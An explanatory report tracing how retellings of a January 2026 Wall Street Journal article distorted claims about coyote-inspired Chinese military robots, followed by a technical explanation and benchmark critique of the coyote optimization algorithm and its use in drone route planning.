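# Coyote-inspired pursuit and robot dogs in China's military AI research

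## What did the January 2026 report say about coyotes and robot dogs?

In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese military researchers draw on the behavior of animals, including hawks and coyotes, to coordinate groups of drones and robots. The article does not appear to describe four-legged robots learning from coyotes how to fight, though other outlets reported this within days. The fullest secondhand account of the article mentions coyotes only once in its body, alongside ants, sheep and whales, in a list about algorithms for cooperation among unmanned machines in general. Robot dogs appear in a different passage, where the animal mentioned is the wolf.

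The Journal's article is paywalled, so readers without a subscription depend on secondhand versions for its wording. The longest is *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, from the Latvian news portal Inbox.lv. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, *Radar Sweep* (2026), reprints the online headline and the opening paragraph. *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), by a blogger with access to the article, quotes several more lines. The three agree where they overlap, apart from small differences typical of translation (Inbox.lv has "pigeons" where the Journal has "doves"). This is decent support for the Inbox.lv text as a whole, though not for each word, and Inbox.lv may have dropped a line with more about coyotes.

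### Why an army wants machines that coordinate themselves

Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) write in *China's War Wolves*, a memo for a Washington think tank, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, has embraced "intelligentized warfare". This is the Chinese term for a systematic effort to bring AI, robotics and unmanned systems into frontline operations. Some Chinese military theorists went further in an October 2024 passage relayed by Inbox.lv, predicting algorithm-driven war with unmanned systems as the main force and swarms as the main way of fighting. They compared AI to gunpowder, which China invented but which many Chinese believe other countries made better use of as a weapon.

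Drones that coordinate with each other are attractive mostly because they need fewer operators. If every drone needs a pilot, 200 drones need 200 pilots, each reacting at human speed over a radio link that an enemy can jam. *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, a retelling of the Journal article by the technology site BGR, mentions PLA demonstrations in which a single soldier launched and controlled 200 drones. One person can't steer that many aircraft individually, so the soldier has to give the group a task and leave the drones to coordinate which of them goes where.

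Large groups are also hard to stop. Conventional air defenses cope badly with many targets at once, and cheap drones can serve as decoys that use up a defender's ammunition before the real attack arrives. *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* quotes the Journal as saying that the PLA's idea is for swarms to "overwhelm enemies or erect impenetrable defenses with minimal human input". The post also cites a serious weakness in present swarms, which depend almost entirely on radio communication between the drones. Electronic attack easily disrupts this communication, so even a swarm that needs little human input may be vulnerable to jamming.

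The coordination is supposed to come from swarm intelligence, a field that covers methods for producing organized group behavior from many simple agents, each following local rules. Duan Haibin, the professor at Beihang University in Beijing whose work opens the Journal's article, co-wrote a 2023 review, *From animal collective behaviors to swarm robotic cooperation*, which traces the behavior of fish schools, wolf packs and bird flocks to simple rules of interaction between individuals. Three such rules are enough to produce flocking in Boids, a computer model from the 1980s. Each simulated bird avoids crowding its neighbors, turns to match their heading, and moves toward the middle of the group. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review, lists what engineers hope to carry over from animals to drones: decentralized control, self-organization,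 the ability to keep working when disturbed, and strategies that adapt to the surroundings.

Swarm intelligence is also the name for a family of search procedures that involve no physical swarm. Suppose a planner wants the most efficient safe route for a drone, but there are far too many routes to check. A computer generates a set of candidate routes, then repeatedly scores them and shifts the poor ones toward the good ones. Animals inspire the rules for shifting routes, and the names of those rules. Particle swarm optimization, which the Chinese review mentions alongside Boids as an early tool for planning drone routes, works this way. A drone that flies the chosen route need not move like any animal, and this distinction is important for understanding the coyote research.

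A robot dog is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog that a person controls remotely or that operates partly on its own. Janes, the defense publisher, described two that the PLA took to a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, weighing about 15 and 50 kilograms. The lighter one runs for two to four hours on batteries in its abdomen. It can walk forward and backward, lie down and jump, and it sends reconnaissance footage to command posts as it moves. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, says it also plans its own routes. This is navigation, which doesn't require the ability to pursue a target or coordinate with other robots.

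The larger, armed machines are called robot wolves. AFP's *Dogs of war* (2025) cites CCTV's description of them as an upgrade of the earlier robot dogs, able to replace soldiers in dangerous conditions. Singleton and colleagues note that Chinese reporting often uses "robotic wolves" for military four-legged robots. The name isn't evidence of whether the software draws on the study of wolves.

### What the article contains

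Josh Chin's article went online on January 24, 2026, and ran on the front page of the print edition on January 26. CSET's notice, *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), gives the first date, and the Hoover Institution (2026) gives the second. CSET is a Georgetown University research center, and Chin quoted one of its analysts, Sam Bresnick. The title of CSET's notice repeats the online headline. According to the blog post, the print headline was "China Plots AI-Driven Military". Most retellings follow the online version, and its headline is probably a large part of why the coyotes became well known.

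The digest's headline mentions coyotes, but its opening paragraph, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints it, does not. The paragraph describes engineers at a military-linked university who needed to simulate clashes between drone swarms. They modeled the defending drones on hawks and the attacking ones on doves, and in a five-against-five test the hawks destroyed every dove in 5.3 seconds. Since the text didn't explain the coyotes in the headline, people understandably supplied the missing part themselves.

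The university was Beihang, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, a common name for seven Chinese universities with long-standing ties to the defense industry. The others are Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. They teach civilian students and publish in open journals like other universities, which is one reason foreign reporters can follow some of their work.

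Chin worked from patent filings, government tenders and university research papers, according to BGR. Inbox.lv's account of the report also lists a conference talk by Duan, a state-media interview with a manufacturer and comments from outside experts. Each kind of source supports a different sort of claim, but none is very good evidence about what Chinese units can do today.

The Journal counted at least 930 Chinese patent filings on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022. A filing shows that an institution thought a method was worth protecting, but not that anyone has built it. A tender is a request to suppliers, so it shows what some part of the military would like to have. According to the blog post, the plans that CSET collected include a ground vehicle that would burst eardrums with sound at 400 decibels. If that figure is right, the vehicle can't work as described, since ordinary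 sound waves in air top out at a little under 200. Bresnick writes in the same post that the military is asking whether some company can deliver this kind of thing at scale. Research papers come closer to working technology, but a paper on coordination may describe only a simulation.

Inbox.lv's account of the report mentions coyotes only once, in its discussion of research papers. After the hawk and dove study, it says that Chinese researchers doing similar work adjusted algorithms based on the behavior of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales, and so achieved "theoretical improvements" in how well unmanned systems cooperate. It gives no institution, experiment or type of machine for this work.

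The sentence casts doubt on the popular version in three ways. The coyote research is "other" work, so it is not part of the Beihang project with the hawks. It concerns unmanned systems in general, which could include robot dogs but also boats and aircraft. Ants, sheep, coyotes and whales would also be an odd set if the subject were hunting, since sheep don't hunt. They all live in groups, and computer scientists have borrowed ideas from their behavior.

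The word "theoretical" is important here, but Inbox.lv's text has probably been translated, so it would be rash to rely on that word alone. *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare*, which draws on the English article, offers some support by also describing the animal-based algorithms as "theoretically" giving large numbers of drones their rules of action. Inbox.lv also reports that Justin Bradley, an expert on autonomous systems at North Carolina State University, thinks the main difficulty is making such algorithms work on real drones in realistic combat.

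In September 2025, China paraded a pack of robot wolves. Their maker, the state-owned China South Industries Group, told state media that it was working on ways to combine the packs with swarms of aircraft. The passage on the robots in Inbox.lv's relay of the report contains nothing about engineers studying an animal's behavior or about how the robots choose or follow a target.

The line under the online headline, which the news aggregator Ben's Bites preserves, also helped link coyotes to pursuit. It describes the Chinese military's focus on drones that can "pick off prey" or "robots that can chase down enemies". The first phrase fits the hawks of the opening paragraph. The second has no obvious match in the relayed text, which mentions no robot chasing anyone, and is perhaps an editor's summary of the robot wolves. But because the headline above it ends in "Coyotes", a reader could easily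 match the hawks with the drones that pick off prey and the coyotes with the robots that chase.

### How retellings joined the coyotes to the robots

The Journal's sentence about the PLA's focus, as quoted in the blog post, lists drones, robot dogs and other autonomous systems, but no animals. The summary at Ben's Bites has nearly the same sentence, but adds "learning from hawks and coyotes" after the list of machines. The added phrase seems to come from the headline. Nothing in the summary is flatly false, since Chinese researchers do work on all of these, but readers will connect robot dogs with coyotes because they appear in the same sentence.

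Curry (2026) explicitly connected coyotes to robot dogs in *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs*, published on the technology site eWeek on January 28, four days after the original. According to the article, researchers at a leading military-linked university studied hawks, wolves and coyotes to simulate how drones and four-legged robots should act when they meet an enemy. Sometimes the machines behave like apex predators and pick out weaker adversaries. At other times they follow the survival strategies of coyotes, evading and hiding from more serious threats.

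The digest's opening paragraph also describes a study by a single university in which one side picked out the most vulnerable enemy and the other side dodged. But the side that dodged was modeled on doves, and every machine was a drone. Curry's article has the same structure as this Beihang test, but with coyotes in place of the doves and robot dogs added. Most likely, someone merged the headline with the first paragraph. Curry also describes teams of four-legged robots, modeled on wolf packs, that spread over wide areas to intercept targets. Inbox.lv's relay includes only the robots' name and the manufacturer's plan to link them with aircraft, so Curry might have taken the rest from a part of the article that Inbox.lv omitted, or from elsewhere. The description of coyotes as masters of evasion is harder to defend, because doves had that role in the digest.

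BGR kept more of the original. Its article first names hawks, wolves and coyotes as the animals from which Chinese researchers teach drones to hunt and evade. It later gives the list of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales almost intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. But where Inbox.lv's relay said the researchers adjusted algorithms based on animal behavior, BGR said they "trained AI systems" on the animals. Most people would take training an AI on coyotes to mean feeding it recordings of coyotes, whereas adjusting an algorithm can mean changing a formula.

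A month after the original, DroneXL (2026) published its own version of BGR's retelling. It left out the ants, sheep and whales, which had been the last hint that the coyotes came from a mixed list. It added remarks about how predators behave: hawks don't collide in a dive, wolves don't scatter at random, and "Coyotes coordinate angles of approach." DroneXL doesn't attribute the coyote remark to the Journal or to any Chinese researcher, and it reads as the writer's own comment, added for color. But in the next sentence DroneXL says these behaviors translate well into the logic of swarms, so a reader would reasonably conclude that Chinese engineers had programmed machines to close in on a target from several sides, the way coyotes do. Neither BGR nor Inbox.lv contains a similar passage.

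The retellings also introduced smaller errors. DroneXL wrote in a picture caption that the attack drones were trained on the hawk's pattern, but the hawks in the test were the defenders. Both BGR and DroneXL credit the roughly 60 American swarm patents to American engineers, although Chinese organizations had filed at least ten of them. The changes nearly always make attempts sound like achievements. For example, Duan told the Beijing conference that researchers were trying to mimic the eyes of eagles and fruit flies, but both outlets reported that they had already done it.

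*China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* makes a different kind of error, even though its blogger had the article. It describes Chinese researchers "using actual hawks" to see how they select prey. The Journal's opening, which has engineers "observing how hawks select prey", can be read that way, but nothing in the relays suggests that anyone brought birds into a laboratory. The post also recommends Curry's article as further reading. Anyone who followed that recommendation would have seen both accurate quotations from the Journal and eWeek's claim about evasive coyotes, with no easy way to tell which was better sourced.

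A mistake about the status of the weapons has more serious consequences than a mistake about animals, and the clearest case comes from the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), dated January 25, correctly identifies the animals as hawks and doves, but it describes the swarms as "being actively tested and deployed". It also classes the matter as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than as a hazard, which is a lesser category. An AI wrote the entry, as its labels show. According to the attached explanation, some of the systems are still in development or procurement, but demonstrations and active pursuit imply "realized or imminent harm". A demonstration doesn't imply either kind of harm. The Journal, as quoted by the blogger, described military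 use of advanced AI as "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy". The monitor has a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but people will still cite the entry as the OECD's.

No secondhand account of the Journal's report names the algorithm behind the word "coyotes". Chin's list also includes ants and whales, and both have well-known search procedures named after them, ant colony optimization and the whale optimization algorithm. There is also a coyote optimization algorithm, which appeared in 2018 and which Chinese researchers have since applied to unmanned vehicles. The list most likely refers to work of this sort, though a paper that modeled the movements of real coyotes would overturn this inference.

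## How does the coyote optimization algorithm work?

The coyote optimization algorithm is a search procedure that keeps a population of candidate answers to a problem, divides them into groups called packs, and improves them over many rounds of small changes. It is probably what the *Wall Street Journal* meant by "coyotes", because Chinese drone papers use the algorithm by name and the same list includes ants and whales. Inbox.lv's wording that researchers "adjusted" algorithms also fits, since this field constantly produces modified versions. *XCOA-MLP* (Al-Asaady, Mohd Aris and colleagues, 2025) mentions four modifications of the algorithm before proposing another.

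The sheep on the Journal's list are harder to explain as an algorithm. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) tested 90 search procedures, and its results include ant colony, whale and coyote methods but none named after sheep. A public catalog of nature-based methods has over 250 entries, so a lesser-known sheep method could explain the word. But researchers also simulate flocking and herding, with animals that move roughly as sheep do. If the Journal's sheep came from one of those models, its list mixes two kinds of research and the coyotes could belong to either. The coyote algorithm is still the better guess, mostly because of the drone papers.

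### Searching by trial and improvement

Trial-and-improve procedures like this are called metaheuristics. To use one for planning a drone's route, a planner first has to represent each possible route as a list of numbers. A route with ten waypoints, each with three coordinates, takes 30 numbers, so the problem has 30 dimensions. The planner also needs a way to score routes, with lower scores being better. The score might add up the length of the route and the time spent within range of enemy radar, plus a huge penalty for flying into a hill.

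Repeatedly adjusting a route in whichever direction lowers its score works badly because the score doesn't change smoothly. A small shift of one waypoint can put the drone into a hillside. The score also usually has many separate low points. A route north of a mountain may be better than every slight variation on it and still be much worse than the best route to the south. Mathematicians call such a route a local optimum. A metaheuristic needs only the scores, and its random moves give it some chance of leaving a local optimum. But it doesn't guarantee a good result. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, and nobody knows how far its best answer is from the best possible one.

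Designers of these methods have to balance exploration (trying new places) against exploitation (refining good answers already found). A method that explores too much is little better than guessing, but if it exploits too much, the whole population converges on the first decent solution it finds.

### One round, step by step

Juliano Pierezan and Leandro dos Santos Coelho, two Brazilian engineers, presented the coyote optimization algorithm at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2018. Each coyote is one complete candidate answer. In the route problem, a coyote would be an entire route, with all 30 of its numbers, and a pack would be a handful of alternative routes for the same drone. A pack of coyotes therefore doesn't represent a group of drones, and the algorithm could use 200 coyotes to plan the path of a single aircraft.

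The coyotes start at random positions. In each round, the program finds the best-scoring member of each pack, called the alpha. It also computes each pack's "cultural tendency", the median of its members' positions. It takes this median separately for each coordinate, so in 30 dimensions the result usually matches no actual coyote's position.

Then every coyote tries a move. Al-Asaady and colleagues give the rule as follows, and two other restatements agree with it, by Roeva, Zoteva and Vassilev (2022), in *Generalized Net Model of Coyote Optimization Algorithm*, and by van der Spoel (2024), in *Illuminating the EC-bestiary*:

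new position = old position + r1 × (alpha − random member 1) + r2 × (median − random member 2)

Here r1 and r2 are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the two random members come from the same pack. The program keeps the new position only if it scores better than the old one.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the task is to find the number x that makes x squared as small as possible. The answer is 0, which the algorithm has to find by searching. A pack of five coyotes stands at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The alpha is the coyote at 1, since 1 squared is the lowest score, and the median is 4. The algorithm updates the coyote at 8 using two random members, those at 6 and 3, with r1 and r2 both equal to 0.5. The first term is 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.5 and the second is 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5, so the new position is 8 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 6. This lowers the score from 64 to 36, so the coyote moves.

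Other random draws give different results. The coyote at 4, with random members 3 and 1, would move to 4 − 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, which is worse, so it stays at 4. The alpha, with random members 3 and 4, would move to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which is the exact answer and lies outside the pack's range.

The alpha can do this because the rule shifts each coyote by two other pack members' distances from the alpha and the median, rather than by its own. *Swarm Optimization for Energy-Based Acoustic Source Localization* uses each coyote's own position instead of the random members' positions. The first term is then always zero for the alpha, and the second can only pull it toward the median. In the example, the alpha could move only between 1 and 4, so it would never improve. Readers therefore can't tell which rule a paper used from the algorithm's name alone.

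Each pack then produces one pup. Each of the pup's coordinates comes from one parent, the other parent, or a random draw, and each parent supplies at least one. The exact proportions are unclear. Al-Asaady and colleagues give the same thresholds as van der Spoel for choosing among these sources. Taken literally in 30 dimensions, the thresholds give the pup about two coordinates from the first parent, 14 from the second and 14 at random. It's hard to see why one parent should contribute so little, so this may be a mistake that later writers copied.

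The pup survives only if it scores better than at least one member of the pack. The oldest member it beats then dies, which isn't necessarily the worst. Suppose a pup lands at 3.5 in the example, after the coyote at 8 has moved to 6. The pup beats the coyote at 4 and both of those at 6. If the coyote at 4 is the oldest of these three, it dies and the two with worse scores survive. Removing old members this way probably helps the pack avoid stagnating around positions it found early.

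Finally, a coyote may leave its pack, with a probability of 0.005 times the square of the pack's size. That is 12.5% for a pack of five, 50% for ten and 98% for 14. It would exceed 100% for 15, which is why Roeva and colleagues limit packs to fewer than 15 coyotes. They describe the departing coyote as swapping places with one from another pack, so pack sizes never change. Van der Spoel found the original publication unclear on this point, and the Leiden implementation lets pack sizes vary, with smaller packs more likely to receive newcomers. A good answer found by one pack can reach another only through these moves.

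### What the algorithm takes from real coyotes

A coyote hunting mice or voles usually works alone. It listens for movement in the grass, creeps closer and pounces. Packs, typically a breeding pair with some of their grown offspring, are better able to bring down deer, especially when deep snow slows the prey. Coyotes also hunt ground squirrels alongside badgers. The badger digs into the burrow while the coyote waits above ground, where it may catch a squirrel that bolts. A squirrel that stays below is easier for the badger to reach.

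The algorithm represents none of this, only the social side of coyote life: packs, a dominant member, births, deaths and dispersal. Even that is only "loosely based" on the animals, according to Roeva and colleagues, who note that each pack has a fixed size and one alpha, without the second alpha found in nature. Hammam, Soliman and Hassanien (2019) add in *A Proposed Artificial intelligence Model for Real-Time Human Action Localization and Tracking* that the first version leaves out solitary coyotes.

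The coyotes in the algorithm jump from one list of numbers to another, with no speed limit and no ground to cross, so they aren't chasing anything. The best answer to an ordinary optimization problem also stays where it is, unlike prey. Hills and radar stations can affect the result only because a planner has written them into the score. None of these steps corresponds to DroneXL's remark that coyotes coordinate their angles of approach.

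Even survey writers have misread the name. *Evolutionary Computation, Optimization and Learning Algorithms for Data Science* (2019) says the algorithm is based on how coyotes approach prey to catch it, and treats it as a partial version of the grey wolf optimizer. The pseudocode below that explanation scores the coyotes, picks an alpha and computes the pack's social tendency, none of which involves prey. Since specialists made this mistake with the formulas in front of them, it's not surprising that journalists working from a headline did too.

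The algorithm could still help a machine follow a target. Hammam and colleagues used it to track people in video. Since each coyote is a candidate answer, each one there is presumably a guess about where the person is in the frame. A robot with a camera could use a tracker like this to keep sight of someone. Controlling the robot's movement would be a separate problem. One way to address it would be a behavioral model of hunting, which makes robots move as animals do.

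### How well it performs

Pierezan's doctoral thesis, *New nature-inspired metaheuristics applied to the constrained optimization*, reports that the algorithm outperformed some leading methods on standard test functions, at a 95% confidence level. It also calls the results promising for problems with many dimensions. Inventors nearly always report that their method outperforms others, so independent tests are more informative.

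The most detailed independent test is van der Spoel's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Van der Spoel ran the algorithm on 24 standard functions, designed to be difficult in different ways, in eight sizes from 2 to 50 dimensions. There were five runs per function, each with 200 coyotes and 4,000 rounds, which comes to slightly under a million scored positions per run. The main rivals were particle swarm optimization, the artificial bee colony algorithm, random search and CMA-ES. Random search tries positions at random, so any serious method ought to beat it. CMA-ES is a strong general-purpose method that uses earlier samples to learn where and in which directions to sample next.

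In 2 and 5 dimensions, the coyote optimization algorithm did better overall than CMA-ES. As the number of dimensions rose, it fell behind and began to behave much like particle swarm optimization. In 40 dimensions, it did worse than random search early in the run but later recovered. These results cast doubt on the claim about high-dimensional problems, and they matter for route planning, where ten waypoints already make 30 dimensions.

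The algorithm's performance varied much more between functions than the overall ranking suggests. On one with 101 randomly placed peaks, it did exceptionally well even in 40 dimensions. On another, which is jagged everywhere, it did worse than random search. The thesis also tracked the packs during these runs. On the function with 101 peaks, all the packs converged on the same local optimum, which keeping them separate should help prevent, and the best answer found was moving away from the true one. So the algorithm seems to have scored well there only because it got stuck in a better place than its rivals did. On the jagged function, the packs never settled.

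Five runs per function is not many, and the Leiden implementation makes this worse by drawing r1 and r2 only once, whereas the original draws them again for every coyote. An unlucky draw could therefore affect an entire run. The broad pattern is probably right, but small differences between methods shouldn't carry much weight.

A much larger study, *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), gives some support. It tested 294 implementations of search methods on the same 24 functions in 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, for a total of 1,411,200 runs. Many did badly, and on one function random search beat over 30% of the methods. According to van der Spoel's reading of the results, the coyote optimization algorithm did better on average than both particle swarm optimization and artificial bee colony. This would put it well ahead of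 the worst methods, though CMA-ES variants were stronger overall.

Kůdela's test was far less favorable. Kůdela tested for center bias, a flaw that draws a method toward the middle of the search space whether or not the answer is there. Many popular test functions have their best answer exactly in the middle, so a biased method scores well on them. Kůdela ran each of the 90 methods on 13 test functions, including one with its best answer far from the center as a check, then shifted the functions by 10% of their range and ran the methods again. An unbiased method should do about equally well both times. Particle swarm optimization did, with an average error ratio of 0.97. Kůdela counted a method as biased if its error grew more than tenfold. Of the 90 methods, 47 were biased, including the coyote optimization algorithm, whose error grew by a factor of four million.

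The fault may lie in the software rather than the algorithm itself. Kůdela took the methods from public code collections, chiefly Mealpy (2021), a free library whose version of the algorithm departs from the published rules. Mealpy's version replaces the median with a single average over all coordinates of all pack members. It also multiplies each pup by a random number that is usually between −1 and 1, which pulls all of the pup's coordinates toward zero at once. This gives it a large, undeserved advantage when the best answer is at zero. Kwok (2025), in *Further Commentary on the Sooty Tern Optimization Algorithm and Tunicate Swarm Algorithm*, traced the same flaw in two other animal-named methods to similar operations. One of those methods divides every position by a number between 1 and 2 in each round, so its population drifts toward zero.

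Results from Al-Asaady and colleagues also suggest that the defect Kůdela found is in Mealpy's code more than in the published algorithm, though it still affects anyone who uses the library. They ran the standard coyote optimization algorithm on several of Kůdela's functions, also in 30 dimensions. On one whose best answer is at the center, with a score of zero, the average result was about 36. On another it was 5.6. Methods with a strong center bias typically get these functions almost exactly right, and a four-million-fold average ratio is hardly possible unless the unshifted errors are tiny. The two tests may have used different numbers of tries, so this isn't proof.

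*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, an October 2026 study of building design, shows the practical effect of center bias. It found that Harris hawks optimization came first on 30-dimensional functions whose best answers lay at the center of the search space, but last when the same functions were shifted and rotated. On three engineering problems, it finished in the lower half. A drone's best route, like a building's best design, need not lie in the middle of the search space.

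### The dispute over animal names

Many specialists regard the number of methods named after animals as an embarrassment. Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, in *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017), accept that metaphors helped to inspire early methods, but argue that a metaphor can't justify a design. They sum up their case against such work as "it is not science". If an animal does something similar to a step in a search procedure, that is no evidence that the step will help the search. Some methods are even named after fireworks, mine blasts and cloud formation, which don't optimize anything.

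Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle make a more specific charge, that the names disguise old methods. They examined several popular algorithms and concluded that they contained nothing new once the animal vocabulary was removed. One of their papers, cited in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (2026), covers six "misleading" techniques, including the grey wolf and whale algorithms. The whale on the Journal's list may therefore refer to a method that these critics consider relabeled. Such duplicates are hard to spot because, as *Mitigating Metaphors* (2019) explains, inventors often coin new terms for established concepts, and even a trained reader needs considerable time to work out what an algorithm does. In the coyote optimization algorithm, for example, a list of numbers is called a "social condition" and a score is called "adaptation."

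The six techniques don't include the coyote optimization algorithm, but its main components resemble those of older methods. Differential evolution, which dates from the 1990s, also shifts each candidate by scaled differences between members of the population and keeps the shift only if the score improves. Mixing two parents' coordinates is the basic operation of genetic algorithms, some of which also keep separate subpopulations that occasionally exchange members. This comparison is inferred from the formulas and doesn't show that the algorithms are equivalent. Roeva and colleagues say the algorithm's structure differs from that of other metaheuristics. The particular combination may well be new, and its most distinctive parts are the median and the age rule.

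Pierezan's thesis defends the continuing search for new algorithms on the grounds that no single one performs well on every type of problem. The "no free lunch" theorem supports that premise, but it shows only that users need more than one method. It gives no reason to think that another animal-inspired algorithm will be useful. *Route Planning Using Nature-Inspired Algorithms* (2023) makes a milder case, that natural metaphors help people think abstractly about different solutions. This is plausible as an account of how researchers get ideas, and critics mostly accept it.

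Vermetten and colleagues accept much of the criticism but argue, more convincingly, that it is counterproductive to dismiss a method because of how its inventors present it. They would rather test the methods. Their results support this, since cuckoo search performed especially well in their benchmark even though earlier work had shown it to be a reformulation of an existing method. Lack of novelty affects how much credit an inventor deserves, but it matters little to a user who only wants a good route. Removing the animal metaphor doesn't guarantee a sound method either. Kůdela points out that the inventors of the Runge Kutta optimizer denounced metaphor-based methods in their abstract and offered a purely mathematical alternative, which then failed the center-bias test badly.

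Supporters can also cite the algorithm's long record of use. *Advances in coyote optimization algorithm* (2023), a review, covers applications in image segmentation, wireless networks and electric power systems, and describes the algorithm as successful compared with several other methods. The value of that comparison depends on which methods were chosen. Vermetten and colleagues warn that even random search would look good against sufficiently bad methods, which are easy to find.

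Results for modified versions need similar care. Al-Asaady and colleagues added a "leader pack" of top coyotes to speed up the exchange of good answers, and tested it in six settings on 14 functions. It improved the results on many functions, sometimes enormously, but on three the unmodified algorithm had a better average than the modified one in all six settings. Testing only the favorable functions could have made the modification look better across the board. Similarly, if a drone paper shows an "improved" coyote optimization algorithm beating the grey wolf and whale optimizers on a few simulated maps, that is weak evidence until someone also compares it with a strong method such as CMA-ES.

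## Which Chinese institutions have used the coyote algorithm, and for what?

The clearest Chinese case comes from Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. There, Chen and Meng (2022) modified the coyote optimization algorithm to plan a drone's route before takeoff (*UAV offline path planning based on self-adaptive coyote optimization algorithm*). They tested it on standard mathematical functions and simulated routes.

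Other uses have less to do with combat. At Henan Normal University, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) combined the algorithm with the grey wolf optimizer to sort data into groups, in *Hybrid Coyote Optimization Algorithm With Grey Wolf Optimizer*. A team at the University of Science and Technology Liaoning used the coyote algorithm to run power grids more cheaply and cleanly. Huang, Wu and Mourtzis (2022), in *Mobile Robot Path Planning Based on Improved Coyote Optimization Algorithm*, planned paths for a mobile robot, which is as close as any of this work comes to a robot dog. The catalog entry for their paper gives no institution, so the work may not be from China. The same is true of a 2022 conference paper on a drone that flies through uncertain weather, although six of the 14 works it cites come from Chinese-language journals.

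| Institution | Vehicle | Task | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Drone | Planning a route before takeoff | 30 standard functions and simulated routes |
| Not in the catalog entry | Mobile robot | Planning a path across a map | Simulation on four maps |
| Not identified | Drone | Choosing and reaching several destinations in uncertain weather | Simulation |
| Henan Normal University | None | Sorting data into groups | Data clustering problems |
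| University of Science and Technology Liaoning | None | Balancing cost, losses and emissions in power grids | Two standard grid models |

### Planning a route before takeoff

Chen was a master's student working on drone routes, and Meng is a professor who specializes in mission planning, guidance and control for flight vehicles. They worked on offline planning, in which a computer plans the whole route before takeoff, using what is already known about terrain and dangers. The computer can take minutes to do this, but a drone that meets something unexpected in the air has to replan online, perhaps in a fraction of a second. Chasing a target requires online planning because the target's movements aren't known before takeoff.

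Chen and Meng say that offline planning requires an algorithm to be robust and to have a strong global search, so that it doesn't get stuck in a local optimum. Robustness here probably means consistency. These methods rely on random draws, so two runs on the same map can produce different routes, and both need to be good.

Chen and Meng mainly changed the algorithm's operators, the rules that turn existing candidates into new ones. The original algorithm moves every coyote by the same formula throughout the search. Chen and Meng designed four operators and a learning mechanism that picks a suitable one as the search goes on. Having several makes sense because some are better for exploration and others for exploitation.

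Learning mechanisms of this type often just count the improvements each operator produces, which requires no data about real coyotes. Suppose the program tries each of four operators 25 times, and they produce 10, 5, 4 and 1 improvements. In the next stretch it can use them 50%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the time, and then count again. Chen and Meng's formula may differ from this example. They cite a precedent for the idea, in which Li and Chou made particle swarm optimization self-adaptive to plan a mobile robot's path.

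Chen and Meng also added Lévy flights, a pattern of random movement with many short steps and an occasional very long one. The chance that a step exceeds a long distance s is roughly proportional to 1/s^β, where β is between 0 and 2. When β is 1.5, a common choice, doubling s makes such a step only about 2.8 times rarer. Under a bell curve, doubling the distance from two to four standard deviations makes it about 700 times rarer.

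A program can generate such steps with a method that Mantegna published in 1994, which Chen and Meng cite:

step = u / |v|^(1/β)

Here u and v are random numbers drawn from bell curves centered on zero. If u is 0.7 and v is 1, the step is 0.7. If u stays the same and v is 0.01, the step is about 15. Most draws of v are not close to zero, so most steps are short. In route planning, a short step might shift a waypoint slightly to shorten the route, while a long one could move it to the other side of a mountain, giving the search a way out of a local optimum.

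Lévy flights are the part of this coyote algorithm that most plausibly resembles real animal movement, but the research behind them concerns marine predators, not coyotes. Chen and Meng cite a 2010 *Nature* paper by Humphries and colleagues on how these predators move.

Chen and Meng conclude from simulated routes that their algorithm can adapt to planning problems of different dimensions. More waypoints let a route bend more closely around hills, but going from 10 to 20 waypoints doubles the number of dimensions from 30 to 60. If the conclusion holds up, it would be an improvement on the original algorithm, which van der Spoel found fell behind the best competing algorithm as the number of dimensions increased.

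### The test on 30 functions

Chen and Meng ran the mathematical test on 30 functions from a 2017 competition for search methods. They compared their version with the original coyote optimization algorithm, particle swarm optimization, a genetic algorithm and the grey wolf optimizer. They ranked the five methods on each function by average result, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and then averaged each method's ranks.

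Several printed ranks don't match the printed results. Ranking the results again gives slightly different averages:

| Method | Average rank as printed | Average rank recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive coyote | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Original coyote | 2.13 | 2.27 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.27 | 3.30 |
| Particle swarm | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Grey wolf | 4.83 | 4.67 |

Chen and Meng ranked methods incorrectly on five functions. They ranked the self-adaptive version fourth on F2, where it had the worst result of the five methods, and third on F3, where it came fourth. The largest error is on F10, where they ranked the original algorithm second although its average of 8,927 was the worst. On F7 and F19 they swapped methods with neighboring ranks. They also made a small arithmetic error, since even the printed ranks of the self-adaptive version average 1.33, not 1.30.

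These errors make both coyote versions look slightly better than they were and the grey wolf optimizer slightly worse. Correcting them almost eliminates the genetic algorithm's lead over particle swarm optimization but doesn't change the order of the five methods, so the claim that the new version did best overall still holds. The paper also prints the original coyote algorithm's result on F26 as 30,000, although its rank makes sense only if the result is 300. If 30,000 were correct, the original's average rank would rise to 2.40 and the new version would still rank first.

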